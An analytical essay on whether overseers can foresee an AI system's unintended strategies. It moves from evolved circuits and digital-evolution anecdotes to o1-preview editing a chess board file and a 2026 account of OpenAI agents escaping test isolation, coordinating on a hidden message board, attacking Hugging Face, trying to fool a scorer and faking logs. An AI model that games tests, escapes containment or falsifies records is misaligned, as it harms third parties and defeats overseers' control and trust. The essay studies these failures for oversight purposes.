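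Besides radio waves, nearby equipment influenced some circuits. In earlier experiments, some circuits depended on the oscilloscope Layzell was using to measure them, and stopped working when it was unplugged. Some of the new oscillators ran until somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have produced the radio. A simulation contains only the influences its programmer chose to include, whereas a real circuit is exposed to everything in the room. So although Layzell had limited the parts, the search was still operating in what Arbital calls the real-world domain.

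Once the researchers had looked at the signal, anyone who understood radio could see how the radio circuit worked. The successful oscillators were harder to explain. Replacing their transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. A simulation didn't oscillate even when it included all the stray electrical effects Layzell expected, so an engineer who saw only the design would have had good reason to reject it. The oscillators are therefore closer to Yudkowsky's air conditioner than the radio is, though anyone could check whether the circuit oscillated by switching it on.

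### Creatures that fell over instead of walking

Researchers in digital evolution, who breed programs or simulated creatures by copying, varying and selecting them, had been telling one another such stories for years. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked for first-hand accounts, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*.

Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures to learn to walk, so he scored them by their average speed over ten seconds. Instead, they grew tall and stiff and gained speed by falling over. Peter Krcah had similar trouble getting creatures to jump. He first scored the height of a creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures became towers that never moved. He then measured how far the block that had started lowest rose from the ground. The next creatures were long poles with a heavy head, which toppled head first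 so that the foot swung into the air. They scored nearly ten times higher without jumping. The second trick is a good example of a nearest unblocked strategy.

Other programs interfered with the test itself. A system for repairing faulty software had to fix a program that sorted numbers. It made the program return an empty list, which the tests accepted because nothing in it was out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched some target files. One program deleted the files, and because of how the test was written, every program then received a perfect score.

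In 1997, students at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament for programs playing five-in-a-row, a form of tic-tac-toe, on an unlimited board. One program had evolved to open with a move extremely far away. Its opponents expanded their stored copies of the board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which lost them the game. The move was legal, but a person who had studied only the rules would have thought it pointless, because its effect depended on how the opponents stored the board.

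Charles Ofria's digital organisms are more worrying for people who rely on tests. He wanted to stop them evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested every mutant separately and removed any that copied faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test by its unchanging inputs and stop copying during it. When he varied the inputs, they evolved to do the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test and copying faster afterwards. Neither strategy required an organism to understand what a test was. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each family line.

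These anecdotes support Yudkowsky's point that a system can surprise people without being smarter than they are. We can't use them to estimate how often such things happen, because researchers sent in their most memorable results. We also can't use them to estimate how often people foresee such things, because a result that everyone expected wouldn't have been included in the collection.

Lehman and colleagues also warn about hindsight bias, the habit of overestimating how predictable an event was once we know it happened. For example, it seems obvious in hindsight that a creature scored on speed might fall over. Fixing one problem didn't necessarily help researchers predict the next. Physicists looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon got one with every atom at the same point. They corrected their model to forbid this, but the search then returned an arrangement that broke a different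 physical law, and they gave up the collaboration.

### A chess player that edited the board

Language models can also reach unintended options by reasoning about the computer they are working on. In early 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, tested whether seven models would tamper with a game against Stockfish, a chess engine that none of them was likely to beat fairly. TIME reported that the researchers ran hundreds of trials with each model and gave it a text box where it could write out its reasoning.

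Researchers had seven AI models play chess, and some tried to win by tampering with the game. OpenAI's o1-preview tried this in 37% of its trials and DeepSeek's R1 in 11%, while the other five made no attempt without hints. Only o1-preview won by tampering, in 6% of its trials, or roughly one in six of its attempts. In one game that it was losing, it wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then changed the file that recorded where the pieces were, giving itself a position so strong that its opponent resigned.

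The novice who left the chess program running overnight knew that it could only output moves. The same was true of Stockfish but not of o1-preview, which was playing in the same games and could also change files, including the one that stored the board. Stockfish was much better at chess, so the novice can't judge whether the board is safe by how well a program plays.

The study is much weaker evidence that people fail to foresee such behaviour. The researchers had thought of tampering before they began, and gave some models hints about it. They couldn't have said in advance which models would tamper unprompted, or how often. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, said even the measured rates were approximate, because developers can change a model without telling anyone. o1-preview tampered more often in preliminary trials than in later ones, possibly because OpenAI had tightened its safeguards.

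The experiment arguably invited cheating by combining a nearly impossible task with open access to the game's files, which is a good reason not to treat 37% as a rate for ordinary work. Xataka On's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* notes that people began questioning the conclusions almost as soon as they appeared. Still, impossible tasks and open access are both common outside experiments, and nobody told o1-preview to use its access to get around the task.

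OpenAI's newer o1 and o3-mini models didn't tamper with the chess files. It isn't clear whether OpenAI had made them less inclined to cheat in general or had only stopped this kind of cheating. If 300 trials produced no tampering, the 3/*n* rule would put the true rate below about 1%, but only for this game. A model that had only been stopped from tampering with chess files might still cheat at another task.

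### What OpenAI had seen by May

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They were supposed to work separately and without Internet access.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both kinds of forbidden behaviour had appeared during training two months earlier. On 12 May, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May, an agent had reached the Internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* adds an alert in June. Staff had several chances to respond:

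| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An agent using a shared message board, and forbidden Internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July outage |
| 27 June | A security alert, which they traced to agents using the message board | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | A security problem, after heavy agent activity had caused an outage | They closed the routes they knew of, cleared the board and resumed testing |
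| 19 July | Another alert about unusual activity | They investigated, and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents had a new message board by 8 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. By about six weeks before the attack, OpenAI staff had already seen agents communicate and get online, so nobody there had to imagine either possibility. It would have been harder to foresee what the agents would do next, though even that may have had a precedent. Willison (2026), a software blogger, wrote in September that OpenAI agents had already attacked RubyGems, a public code repository, in May. OpenAI hadn't disclosed that attack, and it is unclear who in the company knew of it before July.

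According to The Decoder, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, had wanted an inquiry to establish whether the behaviour emerged suddenly and whether particular training runs had reinforced it. OpenAI answered that during one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, agents increasingly communicated without permission and probed off-limits parts of their environment, and some were rewarded for it. Overseers can hope to catch a gradual rise like this.

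OpenAI had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. It estimates that the monitors it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be a little optimistic, because by then OpenAI had improved its monitoring with this incident in mind.

Overseers could also have predicted trouble on the tasks that no model had solved, even without predicting what form it would take. Before the attack, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Like the chess models facing Stockfish, the agents were stuck on something they couldn't do the intended way.

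### What surprised an investigator

Three outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to understand the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names them as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Cotra also wrote a personal account of five things she had got badly wrong before the investigation.

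About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. She had known that several models were involved, but supposed that a few agents had escaped separately or that one had created some helpers. The agents' main message board held more than 70,000 messages and files posted in less than a week. She had read that agents were leaving notes, but thought this might be a garbled description of something harmless, such as the summaries agents write for their own use.

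The agents had already found a way to work out the test's answers, but they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them fool the scorer. She was also wrong, like many people, to assume that they were after the answers.

She was also surprised that some agents risked failing their own task so that the group could learn something, and that agents had been trying to falsify the logs of their work. The investigators discovered these attempts on the second-to-last day. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records, mostly small and fairly obvious tests.

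Cotra misjudged the attack's size and purpose even though she already knew how it had ended. Someone trying to forecast the attack in June would presumably have had a harder time. But she started with little more than OpenAI's first public statement, whereas OpenAI's staff could have read the message board.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI was using a version that checked only whether the answer was right, so trying to deceive it did not raise their scores. This is a problem for the view that overseers can predict results from an agent's aim. An overseer who knew that the agents wanted high scores and exactly how the scorer worked would have expected an agent with the right answer to submit it and stop. To foresee the attack, the overseer would also have needed to know what the agents wrongly believed.

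The agents didn't all behave alike. Some read the message board, recognised that the others were attacking real systems and refused to take part. One proposed politely emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and invited the others to consent or veto. Another agent vetoed it. A single forecast for the whole group would have missed these differences, even if it had been right about most of the agents.

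Once investigators had the records, they could explain what the agents had done. The agents wrote much of their reasoning in abbreviated English, and the flaws they exploited were new but of kinds that security experts understand. An expert who had seen the plan beforehand would probably have recognised that it could work, so the attack isn't an example of strong uncontainability.

That understanding has gaps. According to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026), the METR investigators acknowledged that they had a huge volume of logs, used AI agents to help read them, and had no record of some activity. Cotra couldn't rule out that agents had succeeded in altering records after the period she studied.

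### Incidents after July

In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests, Axios reported. Later cases give some idea of what happens when people are already looking for this behaviour.

On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint says that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 cases public. No court has tested these claims, and a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack. If the figures are right, people outside the company could learn from only about a third of the cases.

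The complaint also alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, an agent in a training run escaped its environment and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until people intervened.

In October, the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task to see how far they would go. It asked them for the official answers to nonexistent problems, supposedly from a mathematics test owned by the research organisation Epoch AI, and told them never to give up. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website for confidential information. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed and found their way back to the real one.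 Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch AI couldn't confirm. If this account is accurate, the researchers expected the agents to misbehave and still failed to keep them off another organisation's website.

A case that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November is harder to explain, although it did no harm. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that an agent wrote scripts for secretly copying outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. Anyone who can read code could see what the scripts were for, but OpenAI isn't sure why the agent wrote them. It thinks the behaviour might have come partly from a safety measure, its efforts to train models to resist prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains hostile instructions.

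### A failure of imagination or of attention

One reading of the 2026 incidents is that people couldn't imagine all the agents' options, but the problem may have been partly disbelief. OpenAI had tested the environment and believed it was isolated, and the agents got out by combining flaws that nobody had known about. Platformer quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote that if someone had posted the events as a story, "it would have been dismissed as too on the nose". This suggests that someone could have invented such a story but others wouldn't have believed it, and overseers who imagine an option and dismiss it are no better protected against it than if they had never thought of it.

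On the other reading, the danger was foreseeable and OpenAI failed to deal with it. An article from the University of Sydney calls the incident "a gross failure of security governance" and argues that talk of agents going rogue shifts the blame to the technology. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports California's allegation that OpenAI created foreseeable threats and ignored warning signs. An attorney general suing a company has a motive to make such claims, but much of the supporting evidence comes from OpenAI. The company concedes that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It also found that adding the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold.

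The misbehaviour was also of a familiar type. The agents' task was to break into software, and they broke into other software. That is much closer to their task than hiring someone to punch an opponent is to playing tic-tac-toe. Researchers had been collecting examples of systems gaming their tests for decades, and the agents were isolated precisely because somebody thought they might otherwise reach something outside.

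Hindsight bias is a fair defence for some of the people involved. If a security team receives 300 alerts a month and only one is serious, stopping work for every alert would be very expensive, and the serious one may stand out only afterwards. But by the end of 27 June, staff had traced the alert to agents that were communicating when they shouldn't have been. Few false alarms probably end with a finding like that.

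The two readings are compatible if we distinguish kinds of options from particular options. People at OpenAI could foresee that agents might try to leave the test environment, but they apparently did not foresee the route, the 700 participants or the mistaken theory about the scorer. Overseers who foresee only the general kind of option can still take steps such as removing a connection, running the monitors or stopping a test at the first sign of trouble, so in this sense the July attack was preventable.

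It was still a case of uncontainability by Yudkowsky's definition. OpenAI had no list of what its agents might do and relied on a bound, the isolated environment, which failed. OpenAI was watching for exactly this by the time of the September escape, which suggests that better attention is not enough to supply a reliable bound. The two-hour delay in stopping that run, however, was a failure of response and had nothing to do with the agent's ingenuity.

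In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI says it first understood the attack mainly as a security issue, and later as the work of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. The change matters for prevention because, even if the flaws that agents used in July were fixed, such models could still look for the nearest unblocked strategy.

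Nearly all of this evidence comes from computer networks, which suit agents that can write code and try things quickly. We can infer little from it about how well people would foresee an agent's options in other settings, such as a negotiation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told an audience in November that losses of control had so far occurred in cyberspace, but predicted that they "could easily occur in financial markets".

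A fairer way to measure foresight would be for staff to write down, before each test, what they think the agents might do and how likely each possibility is. Somebody else could then compare the list with the logs. Cotra in effect made one such prediction in late August 2026, when she wrote that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company.
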